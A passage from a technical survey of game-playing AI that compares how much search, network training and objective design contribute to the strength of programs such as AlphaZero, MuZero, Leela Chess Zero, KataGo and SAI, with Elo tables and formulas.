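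| Program | Policy alone | Value alone | 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

The largest transformer was rated 2,299. It was far stronger than AlphaZero's network without search, about equal to Leela's policy network, and weaker than Leela's value network. It was rated 412 points below the Stockfish version that labelled its training data.

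In this tournament, AlphaZero searching with 400 simulations was rated 693 Elo points above its policy network alone and 478 above its value network alone. Leela's value network, also without tree search, was rated 52 points below AlphaZero with search. Using Leela's value network instead of AlphaZero's therefore gained 426 points, almost as much as adding search to AlphaZero's value network.

The transformer achieved a rating of 2,895 against people on the chess site Lichess in blitz, where each player has only a few minutes. Ruoss and colleagues call this grandmaster level. It reached only 2,299 against other programs on the same site. The 596-point difference is larger than the rating gain from adding search to AlphaZero's value network.

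Ruoss and colleagues offer three possible reasons. Programs play on in lost positions that humans would resign, and sometimes avoid defeat. Humans and programs seldom meet on Lichess, so their ratings may not be comparable. Programs may also punish the transformer's occasional tactical mistakes more severely than humans do.

Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, object to the label "grandmaster" and prefer "master". Online ratings are well above ratings from in-person tournaments, and nobody has tested these networks in long games, which would be needed to settle a claim to grandmaster strength. Ruoss and colleagues say their claim holds only against humans.

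The player rated 2,895 also used some search. In overwhelmingly winning positions, the transformer tended to drift because many moves looked equally winning and it had no memory of an earlier plan. When its five best moves all had predicted winning chances above 99%, Ruoss and colleagues checked this with Stockfish and played the one Stockfish rated highest. Stockfish's help affected only games that were already won, but finishing such games is part of a player's strength.

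Miłosz and colleagues trained a network directly to play without search. They started from a Leela transformer that had learned to predict visit counts and saw two problems with that training. Visit counts describe where a search should look, which is not quite the same as which move is best without search. The training positions also came from games between players that used search, and a network playing without search reaches different positions.

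Their remedy was more self-play, with one evaluation per position and no search. Training raises the probability of moves that turn out better than expected, as measured by

$$A = (1 - v') - v$$

where $v$ is the player's expected score before the move, from 0 to 1, and $v'$ is the opponent's expected score after it. If a player expects 0.50 and the opponent then expects only 0.40, the move gains 0.10. A penalty keeps some probability on every move that the original network considered promising. Without it, self-play collapsed onto a single line of play.

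After about two thousand training steps, the share of puzzles solved rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, and playing strength stayed the same or rose slightly. The small gain suggests that imitating a search had harmed this network little, or that the additional training was too brief to undo much of the harm. The training fixed puzzles that the network had been close to solving. In 71% of the puzzles that the original network failed, the solution was already its second choice, and the new training recovered no solution to which the original network had given a probability below about 5%.

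Another version, trained only on puzzles, made the largest gains on puzzles but lost about 260 Elo in games. Ruoss and colleagues' results show a milder mismatch between puzzle accuracy and playing strength. Their transformer solved 95.4% of puzzles and AlphaZero with search solved 95.6%, but AlphaZero was 171 points stronger. Puzzle accuracy is therefore a poor substitute for matches when measuring what search adds.

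### Why no component has a fixed share

A program's strength can't be divided into percentages between its network and its search. Silver, Huang and colleagues' ratings of the 2016 version of AlphaGo, with its components in several combinations, show why. That program had separate policy and value networks. It judged a position by combining the value network's estimate with the result of a rollout, a fast game played to the end with a simple rule for choosing moves. Versions without the policy network took their priors from a much cruder pattern-based predictor.

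| Search guided by the policy network? | Positions judged by | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Value network and rollouts | 2,890 |
| Yes | Rollouts | 2,416 |
| Yes | Value network | 2,177 |
| No | Value network and rollouts | 2,077 |
| No | Value network | 1,655 |
| No | Rollouts | 1,457 |
| Policy network alone, no search | – | 1,517 |

The version with rollouts only is rated 1,457, and adding both networks raises it to 2,890. If the policy network is added first, it contributes 959 points and the value network 474. If the value network is added first, it contributes 620 and the policy network 813. The total gain is 1,433 either way, but the policy network's share is 67% in the first order and 57% in the second. Averaging the two gives 62%, though averaging is only a convention for splitting the total.

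The cause is interaction between components. For two components $A$ and $B$, one can measure it as

$$I = E_{AB} - E_A - E_B + E_0$$

where $E_{AB}$ is the rating with both, $E_A$ and $E_B$ are the ratings with one of them, and $E_0$ is the rating with neither. Only if $I$ is zero does each component have a value of its own. For the policy and value networks, in a program that has rollouts, $I$ is −146. The two partly do the same job, so removing one of them understates how much they contribute together. For the policy network and rollouts, in a program that has the value network, $I$ is +291. Each makes the other more useful, and adding up the losses from removing them separately counts some points twice.

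In this table, the gain from search depends on what it is combined with. Adding search to the policy network raises its rating by 660 points when the value network evaluates positions, 899 when rollouts do, and 1,373 when both do. Search with rollouts but neither neural network is rated slightly below the policy network alone.

In AlphaGo Zero the dependence must be even stronger. With random weights, its search would average meaningless evaluations and get useful information only from simulations that reached the end of a game. Search would therefore add very little to an untrained network, whereas it added 2,130 points to the trained one. Neither figure is the true contribution of search, because the gain depends on the network.

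Which policy network plays better also depends on the search budget and on whether that budget is counted in time or simulations. When Silver, Huang and colleagues averaged a larger policy network over the eight rotations and reflections of each board, it won 69% of games against AlphaGo's policy network without search. When both were used in search with equal time, the program with the larger network won only 5%. Each evaluation took 55 milliseconds instead of 4.8, so its search completed far fewer simulations. A test with equal simulations would not have shown the effect of this slowdown.

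A network that plays better without search can guide the search worse, even if it runs at the same speed. AlphaGo's developers improved a policy network through self-play until it won more than 80% of its games against the version trained on human moves. The search still worked better with the human-trained version. The developers presumed this was because humans consider a varied set of promising moves, while self-play had taught the network to concentrate on a single best move.

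The value of extra search differs between games. KataGo gains an estimated 834 rating points from fifty times as many simulations, or about 490 points for each tenfold increase. Braun's chess program gained 137 points from its last tenfold increase. The difference is partly because draws hold down rating gaps in chess, and partly because KataGo was rated only against related programs.

A stronger network does not consistently gain more or less from search. In Go, search added 1,373 Elo points to the 2016 program and 2,130 to AlphaGo Zero, which had the stronger network, though the two used different hardware and search methods. In Ruoss and colleagues' chess tournament, 400 simulations added 566 points to Leela's policy and 693 to AlphaZero's weaker one.

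The choice of opponents can even change which of two versions looks stronger. In the 2016 tournament, AlphaGo's policy network without search won 78% of its games against the version that searched with rollouts and no neural networks, although their ratings differ by only 60 points, which predicts a 59% win rate. But against Pachi, an older Go program that relied on search, the searching version won 78% of its games and the policy network only 55%.

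## What search contributes during training, and how training trades against thinking time

The rating a program loses when it plays without search doesn't include what search contributed during training. To measure that contribution, an experimenter has to remove search from training too.

These programs use search in three ways. During training, search produces the targets that the policy learns to imitate. It also chooses the moves in the training games, which determine the positions the network learns from. After training, it chooses the program's moves in matches. One search per move normally serves both training purposes, but they can be separated. A program can train its policy on the search result while playing moves drawn directly from the policy, or it can play the moves search chooses while training the policy on a different target.

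### Removing search from one use at a time

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran this experiment with MuZero on eight tasks. The three simulated control tasks were swinging up a double pendulum (Acrobot), making a two-dimensional cheetah run, and making a humanoid stand. The three video games were Ms. Pac-Man and Hero, both from Atari, and Minipacman, a toy version of Ms. Pac-Man with randomly generated mazes. The other two tasks were 9×9 Go and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle that one wrong push can make unsolvable. The search ran 10 simulations per move in Minipacman, 25 in Sokoban, 150 in Go and 50 in the other tasks.

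| Version | Source of policy targets | Moves in training | Moves in tests | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-Step | One-step lookahead | Policy | Policy | 46.7% |
| Learn | Full search | Policy | Policy | 68.5% |
| Data | One-step lookahead | Full search | Policy | 66.7% |
| Learn+Data | Full search | Full search | Policy | 90.3% |
| Full MuZero | Full search | Full search | Full search | 100% |

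On this scale, 0% is the score of an untrained network and 100% is full MuZero's score on the same task. Starting from One-Step, using search to set training targets adds 21.8 points, and using it to choose training moves adds 20.0. Doing both adds 43.6, only 1.8 more than the sum of the two. Also searching during tests adds the last 9.7 points.

Better moves in training help because they lead to positions that weaker play seldom reaches. The One-Step version's score of 46.7% still reflects some planning, because this version uses the learned model to compare actions one step ahead when it computes its targets.

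The medians hide large differences between tasks.

| Task | Learn+Data | Learn | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 100.3% | 91.9% | 109.4% |
| Minipacman | 96.8% | 67.6% | 104.9% |
| Cheetah | 94.8% | 88.8% | 75.7% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 92.5% | 46.0% | 57.7% |
| Sokoban | 88.1% | 69.4% | 0.0% |
| Humanoid | 87.7% | 77.3% | 86.2% |
| 9×9 Go | 55.5% | 48.8% | 34.5% |
| Acrobot | 32.6% | −0.1% | 27.7% |

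In Sokoban, choosing moves by search didn't help without search targets but added 18.7 points with them, so the two uses of search clearly interact there, although they look almost independent in the medians. In Acrobot, training on search targets alone earned no rewards. The cause seems to have been a poor learned model, because the Learn version began to earn rewards when Hamrick and colleagues also trained the model to reconstruct what the program observed.

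The Data version scored highest on Hero and Minipacman, beating even full MuZero. The Hero result may be chance, since full MuZero's ten runs there ranged from about 16,000 to 37,000 points. In Minipacman the ten runs were within 5% of one another, so deep search targets probably did some harm.

Search during play matters a great deal in two tasks, Go and Acrobot. Without search, the trained Go network won 40% of its games against Pachi. With 150 simulations per move it won 72%, a gain of about 235 points by the Elo formula. In the other six tasks, the network without search kept at least 87% of the full score.

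### How much search the training needs

Hamrick and colleagues then limited the depth of the training search to 1, 2, 3 or 5 steps, with the same number of simulations, and tested the resulting networks without search. In most tasks the limit made little difference. Trees two steps deep produced reasonable networks even in Sokoban and Go, although deeper trees produced better ones. In Minipacman, deeper trees did consistently worse, possibly because the ghosts move partly at random, which a deterministic model can't predict.

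Shallow search trees can be enough during training because each round builds on the last. Once the network has learned the results of a two-step search, the next two-step search uses better value estimates, so its results in effect reflect play more than two steps ahead. Policy iteration spreads correct play backwards from the end of a game in the same way.

The search could also use PUCT only for the first move and draw all later moves from the policy. Networks trained with this simpler search were as good as before in every task except Go. The simpler search needs no tree, so it is much easier to run in parallel.

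The number of simulations mattered more. Using more simulations during training generally produced better networks, but in many tasks using the most simulations hurt performance. Two simulations per move were enough to learn Ms. Pac-Man well when the training target was designed for small numbers of simulations.

Schrittwieser and colleagues had found something similar with MuZero's usual visit-count target. They trained several networks on Ms. Pac-Man with different numbers of simulations per move and tested them all with 50, so any difference in score came from training. A network trained with 6 simulations, fewer than the game's 8 actions, still learned an effective policy, but networks trained with more simulations scored much higher. Small budgets that work in Ms. Pac-Man may not work in board games, since ordinary MuZero failed to learn 9×9 Go with 16 simulations.

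Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained a network of the same size on Ms. Pac-Man without search. They used Q-learning, a standard method that learns a value for each action from rewards and from the network's own later estimates. This network learned more slowly than MuZero and its final score was much lower. They conjecture that search gives a stronger training signal than Q-learning's noisy and biased targets. The experiment compares search only with Q-learning, and other training methods without search might do better.

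### Ten times more training for fifteen times less search

If training stores the results of search in the weights, a better-trained network should need less search to play equally well. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured this tradeoff between training and search in Hex. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, with networks ranging from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons, and saved 2,800 snapshots during training. Every snapshot played 1,024 games against each of the others on its board size. The program MoHex plays perfectly on these boards, so Jones could set perfect play at 0 Elo, and the best models reached that level.

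Between random and perfect play, ten times as much training compute raised the best available rating by about 500 Elo. All these ratings used a search of 64 nodes per move, the same as in training. Jones then varied the search on the 9×9 board from 1 node, which is the network alone, to 512. Each tenfold increase in training compute cut the search compute needed for a given playing strength by a factor of about 15, down to a single node.

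An example shows what this exchange costs. Suppose a program trained with $10^{15}$ arithmetic operations needs 450 nodes per move to reach a certain strength. Its network has two layers of 512 neurons, a size that Jones found sufficient for perfect play on 9×9, and each evaluation takes about 500,000 operations. If the network's size stays the same, Jones's ratio gives two other programs of equal strength:

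| Training compute (operations) | Nodes per move | Search compute per move (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{15}$ | 450 | 225 million |
| $10^{16}$ | 30 | 15 million |
| $10^{17}$ | 2 | 1 million |

Moving from the first row to the second adds $9 \times 10^{15}$ operations of training and saves 210 million operations on every move. The savings match the extra training after about 43 million moves, which is at least a million games, since a player makes at most 41 moves in a 9×9 game. The next tenfold increase in training adds ten times as many operations and saves one fifteenth as many per move, so it takes 150 times as many moves to break even. The more games a program will play, the more sense it makes to use computation for training rather than search.

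Jones had expected computation during play to be much less demanding than training, and was surprised that one could replace the other so easily. Jones suggested that this is possible because a search has to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to improve the network over all the positions it may meet. The same example illustrates the difference, since 210 million operations of search replace 43 million times as many operations of training. Jones did not test this explanation, and it doesn't predict the ratio of 15 to 10.

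"Training compute" here includes a lot of search, because the program runs a search for every training move. So the trade is largely between search done in advance, with the results stored in the weights, and search done when the position arises.

Jones's networks could reach perfect play, at which point further search could not improve their moves. No network is known to be near that point in full-size Go. There, extra training might stop being able to replace search well before the search is reduced to a single node, because the network may be too small to store everything a search can find.

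### How far the scaling results extend

Jones noticed that a Hex program with twice its opponent's compute wins about two thirds of the time. The same happens in a toy contest where each player draws random numbers in proportion to its compute and the highest number wins. This suggested that a Hex program might in effect have a pool of strategies proportional to its compute, though Jones said the match could be a coincidence.

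Results from other games count against a general rule. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained AlphaZero programs on Connect Four and on Pentago, a five-in-a-row game in which each turn ends with the rotation of a quarter of the board. They used six training runs for each setting and compared 1,326 programs in Connect Four and 714 in Pentago. They write the expected score of program $i$ against program $j$ as

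$$E_i = \frac{1}{1 + (C_j/C_i)^{k}}$$

where $C$ is training compute and each program has the best network size for its compute. An exponent $k$ corresponds to $400k$ Elo points for each tenfold increase. The toy contest has an exponent of exactly 1. Neumann and Gros calculate about 1.3 from Jones's Hex data, but found 0.55 in both of their own games, or 220 Elo per tenfold increase. With ten times the compute, a program would score about 95% in Hex and 78% in Connect Four. They don't know why the exponents differ. The games may be responsible, or the fact that Jones made networks deeper as well as wider while they changed only the width.

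When training was long enough, strength also grew with network size, by about 350 Elo for ten times as many weights. Neumann and Gros used the two exponents to derive how to divide a training budget between network size and training length. With ten times the compute, the best network is about $10^{0.62}$, or 4.2, times as large, and the remaining factor of 2.4 goes into longer training. Programs on the optimal curve stop training long before they stop improving, because using the remaining compute for a larger network would add more strength.

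Network size complicates the trade-off between training and thinking time. A network 4.2 times as large takes roughly 4.2 times as long to evaluate a position, so it completes about a quarter as many simulations in a fixed time per move.

These laws stop holding once play is perfect, and in some games they fail earlier. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) found that in checkers and in Oware, an African board game about capturing seeds, larger networks were stronger only up to a certain size, beyond which they became weaker. Nearness to perfect play does not explain the decline, since Oware programs trained with other settings reached higher ratings.

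Their proposed explanation starts from how often each position occurs in the training games. In Connect Four, early positions are the most common, and the networks predict them most accurately. A conventional solver takes longest on these same positions because so much of the game is still ahead, which makes the networks a good complement to search.

In Oware and checkers, pieces leave the board as the game goes on, so many games reach the same few nearly empty positions. These late positions are common in the training data, but even a search without a network could solve them. In Oware, the larger networks predicted late positions better and early ones worse. During training, the largest network's error on early positions first fell and then rose again, while its error on late positions kept falling. Its extra capacity went towards predictions that search could easily have supplied, while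 it became less accurate on early positions, where search couldn't make up for the loss.

Neumann and Gros suspect that late positions are harder to forget because their results hardly change during training, whereas the results from early positions shift as the players improve. The evidence for this is incomplete. Removing all the late turns from the training data did not solve the problem in Oware, and the pattern is less clear in checkers. Still, these cases show that more training capacity does not always replace search during play.

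### Training without tree search

Two methods published in 2026 remove tree search from training and find other sources for the targets. The first, called KLENT, comes from Ota, Osa and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*. Its network outputs a policy $P$ and an estimated value $Q$ for every legal move, so no search is needed to compare moves. The policy target is

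$$\pi'(a) \propto \exp\left(\frac{Q(a) + \beta \log P(a)}{\alpha + \beta}\right)$$

This target maximises expected value minus a penalty for departing from the current policy, plus a bonus for spreading probability over several moves. The penalty, weighted by $\beta$, keeps each change gradual, much as PUCT's pull towards the prior does. The bonus, weighted by $\alpha$, keeps the program exploring. With $\alpha = 0$, the formula has the same form as the target in Gumbel search.

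Ota and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.03 and $\beta$ to 0.1. With these settings and correct values, the probabilities of A, B and C in the earlier three-move example change from 70%, 25% and 5% to 11%, 23% and 66%. A single network evaluation gives C a larger share than 100 simulations of PUCT did. KLENT's weakness is that the values must already be right. PUCT evaluates the position after C when its search reaches that position, while KLENT relies on what the network has learned about C from games in which the program played it or a similar move.

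KLENT trains those values on a blend of each game's final result and the network's own estimates from later in the game. Using only final results, or only the estimate one move later, made learning worse, especially in 9×9 Go and Hex. Without the bonus for spreading probability, the program's win rate in Animal Shogi, a tiny version of shogi, rose to 75% and then fell as the policy became almost deterministic.

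Ota and colleagues compared KLENT with several versions of AlphaZero in Animal Shogi, chess on a 5×5 board, 9×9 Go, Hex and Othello. They measured training by the number of steps each program took in the game simulator, including every simulation in a search. KLENT needed 75 million steps to win half its games on average against a fixed set of opponents, while Gumbel AlphaZero needed 300 million. The programs being tested played these matches without search.

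They then added search during play. After 800 million simulator steps of training, every program and its opponent ran 800 simulations per move.

| Game | AlphaZero | Gumbel AlphaZero | KLENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal Shogi | 31% | 67% | 63% |
| 5×5 chess | 64% | 70% | 81% |
| 9×9 Go | 7% | 37% | 89% |
| Hex | 8% | 47% | 98% |
| Othello | 51% | 47% | 55% |
| Average win rate | 32.2% | 53.6% | 77.2% |

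A network that has never learned from a tree search can therefore guide one well. KLENT's lead is largest in Go and Hex, which have many legal moves per position. In Animal Shogi and Othello, the differences between KLENT and Gumbel AlphaZero are within about two standard errors.

But the training budget in this comparison was small. AlphaZero's Go training used 21 million games with 800 simulations per move. At roughly 200 moves per game, that is about 3.4 trillion simulations, more than 4,000 times the budget here. When every simulation counts against such a small budget, a program that searches can play very few games. Ota and colleagues also found KLENT competitive with AlphaZero in full-size Go, but they don't claim that KLENT would be stronger with unlimited compute.

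*The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer, 2026) uses an even simpler method. The network has only a value output, and the program still looks ahead, but only by one move. At each turn, it evaluates the position after every legal move, and the best result becomes the training target for the current position. The program usually plays that best move, but in the smaller games it plays a random one 30% of the time. In the three-move example, the target would be 0.60 at once, because the program evaluates C whatever its prior.

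Training did not break down in any of the 20 runs on Connect Four or the 20 on 7×7 Hex. Researchers had reason to expect that it would, because the network learns from its own estimates, so errors can compound. Boige and colleagues suggest that errors may partly cancel in games with alternating turns, because an overestimate for one player becomes an underestimate for the opponent one move earlier.

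Boige and colleagues could compare learned values with the truth because exact solvers exist for both Connect Four and Hex. Their program's values were more accurate than AlphaZero's, even when AlphaZero trained with 512 simulations per move. One reason may be that AlphaZero learns from the results of whole games, which depend on every later mistake. Their program then played against AlphaZero with 512 simulations, choosing its own moves by one-step lookahead. It scored 45.5% in Connect Four, where it needed at most 7 evaluations per move, and 69% in Hex, where it needed at most 49.

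In Othello and 9×9 Go, one-step lookahead lost to MiniZero's AlphaZero program, which used 200 simulations per move. But MiniZero became stronger in both games when Boige and colleagues replaced its values with their own and kept its policy and search. Good values could therefore be learned without tree search, although choosing strong moves in these larger games still required it during play. They haven't tried chess or full-size Go.

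### Dividing the credit

Boige and colleagues conclude that search may matter more for choosing moves during play than for learning values. Hamrick and colleagues concluded almost the opposite about MuZero. Both can be right, because the experiments tested different things. Hamrick and colleagues measured how much MuZero depends on search by removing it from a learning method designed around it. The 2026 methods substitute something else for search, which shows how far it can be replaced. The tasks also differed, since most of Hamrick and colleagues' were control problems and video games, where search during play adds little.

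Turning off MuZero's search after training reveals only part of what search contributes. Full MuZero's median score is 53.3 points above One-Step's, and removing search only from play loses 9.7 of those points, or 18%. The other 82% remains in the network's weights. A tester who compared only the finished program with and without search would credit that 82% to the network.

AlphaGo Zero's 2,130-point gap has the same limitation. No experiment shows what its network would have learned without search during training. The result would depend on what replaced search. Q-learning did much worse than search in Ms. Pac-Man, while KLENT did better than AlphaZero at a small training budget. To measure what search contributes to training, researchers therefore need to name the replacement method and give both methods the same compute.

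The policy learned to imitate searches that maximised the network's value estimates. If those estimates were too high for some kinds of position, the policy may have learned to steer towards such positions, and would still do so with search turned off.

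## How the programmers state the objective

A tester needs to know which objective the programmers specified to tell whether a program pursues the wrong one. The programmers specify it in four places, and a mistake in each affects play differently.

| Where people state the objective | Example | Sign of a wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for each result | Win +1, draw 0, loss −1 | The program trades wins, draws and points at a rate its makers would reject |
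| Rules that decide the result | Tromp-Taylor scoring | It wins by its own count and loses by the tournament's |
| Extra training targets | Who will own each point on the board | It judges positions worse, but doesn't pursue the target |
| Utility that the search maximises | Chance of winning plus a term for score | Its style changes with a setting, while its weights stay the same |

### The reward for winning, drawing and losing

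AlphaGo Zero maximises the probability of winning. Silver and colleagues explain that AlphaZero maximises the expected result instead, because chess and shogi also have draws. It scores a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. Placing a draw exactly halfway between a loss and a win is a decision about risk. Suppose one chess move leads to a win 30% of the time, a draw 60% and a loss 10%, while another leads to a win 40% of the time, a draw 30% and a loss 30%. Their expected rewards are 0.20 and 0.10, so AlphaZero should play the first.

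In an Armageddon game, a draw counts as a loss for White. With draws scored at −1, the first move is worth −0.40 to White and the second is worth −0.20, so the second is better. A program with the ordinary reward would still play the first and draw games it needed to win, even though its network and search worked correctly.

The reward also reaches the network only indirectly, through a training loss that stands in for good results. In *AlphaZeroES*, Martin and Sandholm (2024) kept AlphaZero's search and network design but adjusted the weights to raise the score directly, using evolution strategies, which need only the score that each set of weights achieves. This did better than the usual loss in several single-agent environments, but they did not test two-player games.

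### Why 99% by half a point beats 97% by twenty

A reward that depends only on winning is the same for a narrow win as for a large one. The invented Go moves below show how this affects a player who is ahead and one who is behind.

| Position | Move | Chance of winning | Possible margins | Expected reward | Expected margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead | Safe | 99% | Win or lose by 0.5 | 0.98 | +0.5 |
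| Ahead | Ambitious | 97% | Win or lose by 20 | 0.94 | +18.8 |
| Behind | Gamble | 5% | Win by 0.5 or lose by 40 | −0.90 | −38.0 |
| Behind | Quiet | 2% | Win by 0.5 or lose by 1.5 | −0.96 | −1.5 |

When ahead, the program plays the safe move, giving up about 18 points on average to win 20 more games in every thousand. When behind, it plays the gamble, because a loss by 40 points counts the same as a loss by 1.5. Both moves carry out the stated objective correctly, though a spectator might call the first slack and the second desperate. The rules of Go award the game to whoever has more points, by any margin. The objective would be wrong only if the programmers wanted something else, such as a teaching program that demonstrates the best endgame moves.

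Such programs sometimes lose points without making the win any safer. Once every reasonable move wins 99.9% of the time, a good endgame move and a wasteful one have almost the same chance of winning. A longer search can help show whether a move gives up points for safety. If the move that loses points has a clearly higher value, the program is trading points for safety, but if the values are equal, its objective doesn't favor either move.

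Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI*, compared wasteful moves on the 9×9 board by Leela Zero, an open reimplementation of AlphaGo Zero, and their own program SAI, which they had set to seek points. Against the same weaker opponent, Leela Zero won all 200 of its games and SAI won 194. Two strong amateurs then assessed 20 wins by each program without knowing which program had played. In these games, Leela Zero won by 6.3 points on average and SAI by 16.0. The assessors found no wasteful moves in 11 of Leela Zero's games and 18 of SAI's. The programs used different networks, so seeking points may not have caused SAI's six losses.

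Rewarding a program only for the result, however it wins, can also lead it to miss wins. Schmidt, Moran and colleagues (2019), in *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric*, trained AlphaZero with such a reward on a small game in which two chess kings race to opposite ends of a 3×9 board. A game still unfinished after 180 turns was a draw. The program went through a long stage in which, against a perfect opponent, it kept a winning position but delayed finishing until the game was drawn. Since a draw earned less than a win, this was a failure of learning. The reward did not favor quick wins, so the program learned habits that worked only against opponents who eventually made a mistake.

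### Rewarding the margin

Rewarding the margin itself, the obvious remedy, produced a weaker program in *Leela Zero Score* (Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues, 2022). The program trained on the 9×9 board, and its reward was the final score divided by 81, the number of points on that board. After 1.4 million self-play games, it was about 1,500 Elo weaker than SAI, which had trained on wins for a comparable number of games. A strong amateur beat it in 14 of 15 games. It did not sacrifice a few stones for a better result, and in balanced positions it played so aggressively to widen the margin that it lost.

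Some overreaching follows from the objective, because an even chance of winning by 30 or losing by 10 has an expected margin of +10, which is higher than a certain win by 5. But the objective can't explain the whole deficit, because with perfect play, the move that guarantees the largest margin also wins whenever any move does. Refusing a sacrifice that would gain points overall is a mistake under either objective, so the program had also learned its own objective badly.

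The training loop also contained two objectives. Pasqualini and colleagues trained each network on score margin but, as in AlphaGo Zero, promoted it only if it won enough games against its predecessor. A programmer who changes the reward should check the rest of the loop for the old objective.

Schmidt and colleagues proposed a reward that doesn't require anyone to decide how much a faster or larger win is worth. People only rank the possible outcomes, and a player's reward is the share of recent games that ended worse for that side. In the kings' race, a program trained with this reward learned to win quickly as well as reliably.

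Ranking still determines how much risk of losing the program should accept for a faster win, and this trade-off depends on the distribution of recent games. Suppose half of those games were wins. On a scale from −1 to 1, the slowest win is then worth about 0, the fastest win 1 and the fastest loss −1. A gamble with a 60% chance of the fastest win and a 40% chance of the fastest loss is worth 0.2, so the program should choose it over a certain slow win. Schmidt and colleagues also offer a version with a bonus for winning. At the setting they tested, the slow win is worth 0.25 and the gamble 0.15, so the program should choose the slow win, but someone again has to set a number, the size of the bonus.

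### The rules that decide who won

Go players normally agree at the end which stones are dead and remove them before counting. Tromp-Taylor scoring, which these programs use in training, treats every stone on the board as alive. Morandin and colleagues point out that Tromp-Taylor and Chinese scoring match only if play continues until neither side can move without losing points. A program that stops earlier may win under one method and lose under the other. One attack on KataGo exploits this difference.

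When the objective ignores margin, a small error in the rules can turn a win into a loss. Under Chinese rules, White receives one point for each of Black's handicap stones, while American rules give one point fewer in total. KataGo's sample configuration file, *gtp_example.cfg*, has a setting for this bonus. If the operator chooses the American bonus for a game under Chinese rules, KataGo playing Black can aim for what it counts as a half-point win but is officially a half-point loss. Its moves would look normal, but the error would show up as a run of narrow losses in which its value output predicted a win until the end.

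KataGo's network takes the rules and the komi (the points White gets for moving second) as inputs, and Wu varied both in training. He usually kept the komi within a few points of 7, but drew it from a much wider range in 5% of games. The same trained network can therefore play under several definitions of winning, but the operator has to specify the right one.

### Targets that shape learning and targets that steer moves

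An extra training target becomes part of the objective only if its prediction influences the choice of moves. The search that Wu describes does not maximise KataGo's predictions of ownership or of the opponent's reply. Wrong ownership labels would distort layers that the policy and value also use, so the program would evaluate positions less accurately, but it would not choose moves to gain the mislabelled points.

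KataGo's score prediction affects both what the network learns in training and which moves the program chooses in play. Replacing one output with random numbers during play, and changing nothing else, tests for the second role alone. The moves change if the search uses that output, as it does with KataGo's score, and otherwise stay the same.

### KataGo's score term

KataGo's search maximises the following utility, where $x$ is the final margin in points:

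$$u(x) = \operatorname{sign}(x) + c_{\text{score}}\,\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{x-x_0}{b}\right)$$

The first term is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The second rewards points, with a weight $c_{\text{score}}$ of 0.5 for the first two days of Wu's main training run and 0.4 after that. In the second term, $b$ is the width of the board and $x_0$ is the centre, which KataGo sets before each search to the average final score that its network predicts for the current position.

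The arctangent is steepest at the centre and flattens on both sides. On a full-size board with a weight of 0.4, an extra point of score near the centre is worth about two thirds of a percentage point of winning chance. Nineteen points from the centre, an extra point is worth half as much. The search therefore favours likely small gains, and a remote chance of a very large gain adds little.

The score term reverses both choices in the earlier example. The calculation uses a centre of +10 for the player ahead and −20 for the player behind. It applies the formula directly to the two possible margins of each move, whereas KataGo averages over a bell curve of possible scores.

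| Move | Utility from winning alone | Utility with the score term |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| Ambitious | 0.94 | 1.05 |
| Gamble | −0.90 | −1.09 |
| Quiet | −0.96 | −0.76 |

Any win still has a higher utility than any loss, because both terms rise with the margin. But when results are uncertain, the search will give up some chance of winning to gain points. In this example, it would prefer the ambitious move until that move's winning chance fell to about 89%. Wu added the term to make KataGo more useful for analysing human games and for handicap play, where people want sensible moves even when the winner is clear. The paper does not separately measure how the term affects the number of games won.

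Moving the centre keeps points valuable in lopsided games. If the centre stayed at zero, one more point would be worth less than a third as much to a player 30 points ahead. Moving it also changes the utility from one search to the next, so a tester can't directly compare the raw utilities of two successive moves.

A May 2024 version of the *gtp_example.cfg* file splits the score weight into a fixed part of 0.10 and a part of 0.30 that moves with the predicted score. Anyone can edit these numbers without retraining the network.

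### Changing the objective during play

SAI shows how much such a change can cost. Its network predicts the expected margin $\alpha$ on the board and a confidence $\beta$, and calculates the chance of winning with $x$ bonus points as

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\alpha+x)}}$$

During play, the search can evaluate positions with an imaginary bonus or penalty. At the strongest setting, the adjustment makes the current position look even, so the search has to gain points to improve its evaluation. Morandin and colleagues tested three strong networks this way, without changing their weights.

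| SAI's colour and opponent | Wins, ordinary objective | Wins, strongest score-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| White against a much weaker network | 97.2% | 80.8% |
| White against the same network | 69.2% | 43.8% |
| Black against the same network | 30.0% | 0.5% |

Against the weaker opponent, White's average margin in the games it won rose from 7.5 points to 31.2. Black, which starts slightly behind at this komi, lost the most strength. When a player is behind, the adjustment hides the deficit, so the search doesn't choose the risky moves needed to win. With a slightly milder setting, Black won only 0.8% of games against the same network. When Morandin and colleagues applied that setting only in positions where SAI's winning chance was above 50%, Black won 26.8%.

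A distorted evaluation can also serve the programmers' goal better than an accurate one. In a handicap game the stronger player starts far behind, so a value learned from self-play between equal players makes almost every move look lost. Three SAI networks each played a weaker network, giving it two handicap stones and receiving 6.5 points. Two of the three won less than 5% of these games. With a moderate adjustment to the evaluation, those two won 12.0% and 22.5%, but the third didn't benefit. KataGo has a similar setting that biases its evaluations as if it were stronger or weaker than its opponent, and by default it turns this on automatically in handicap games.

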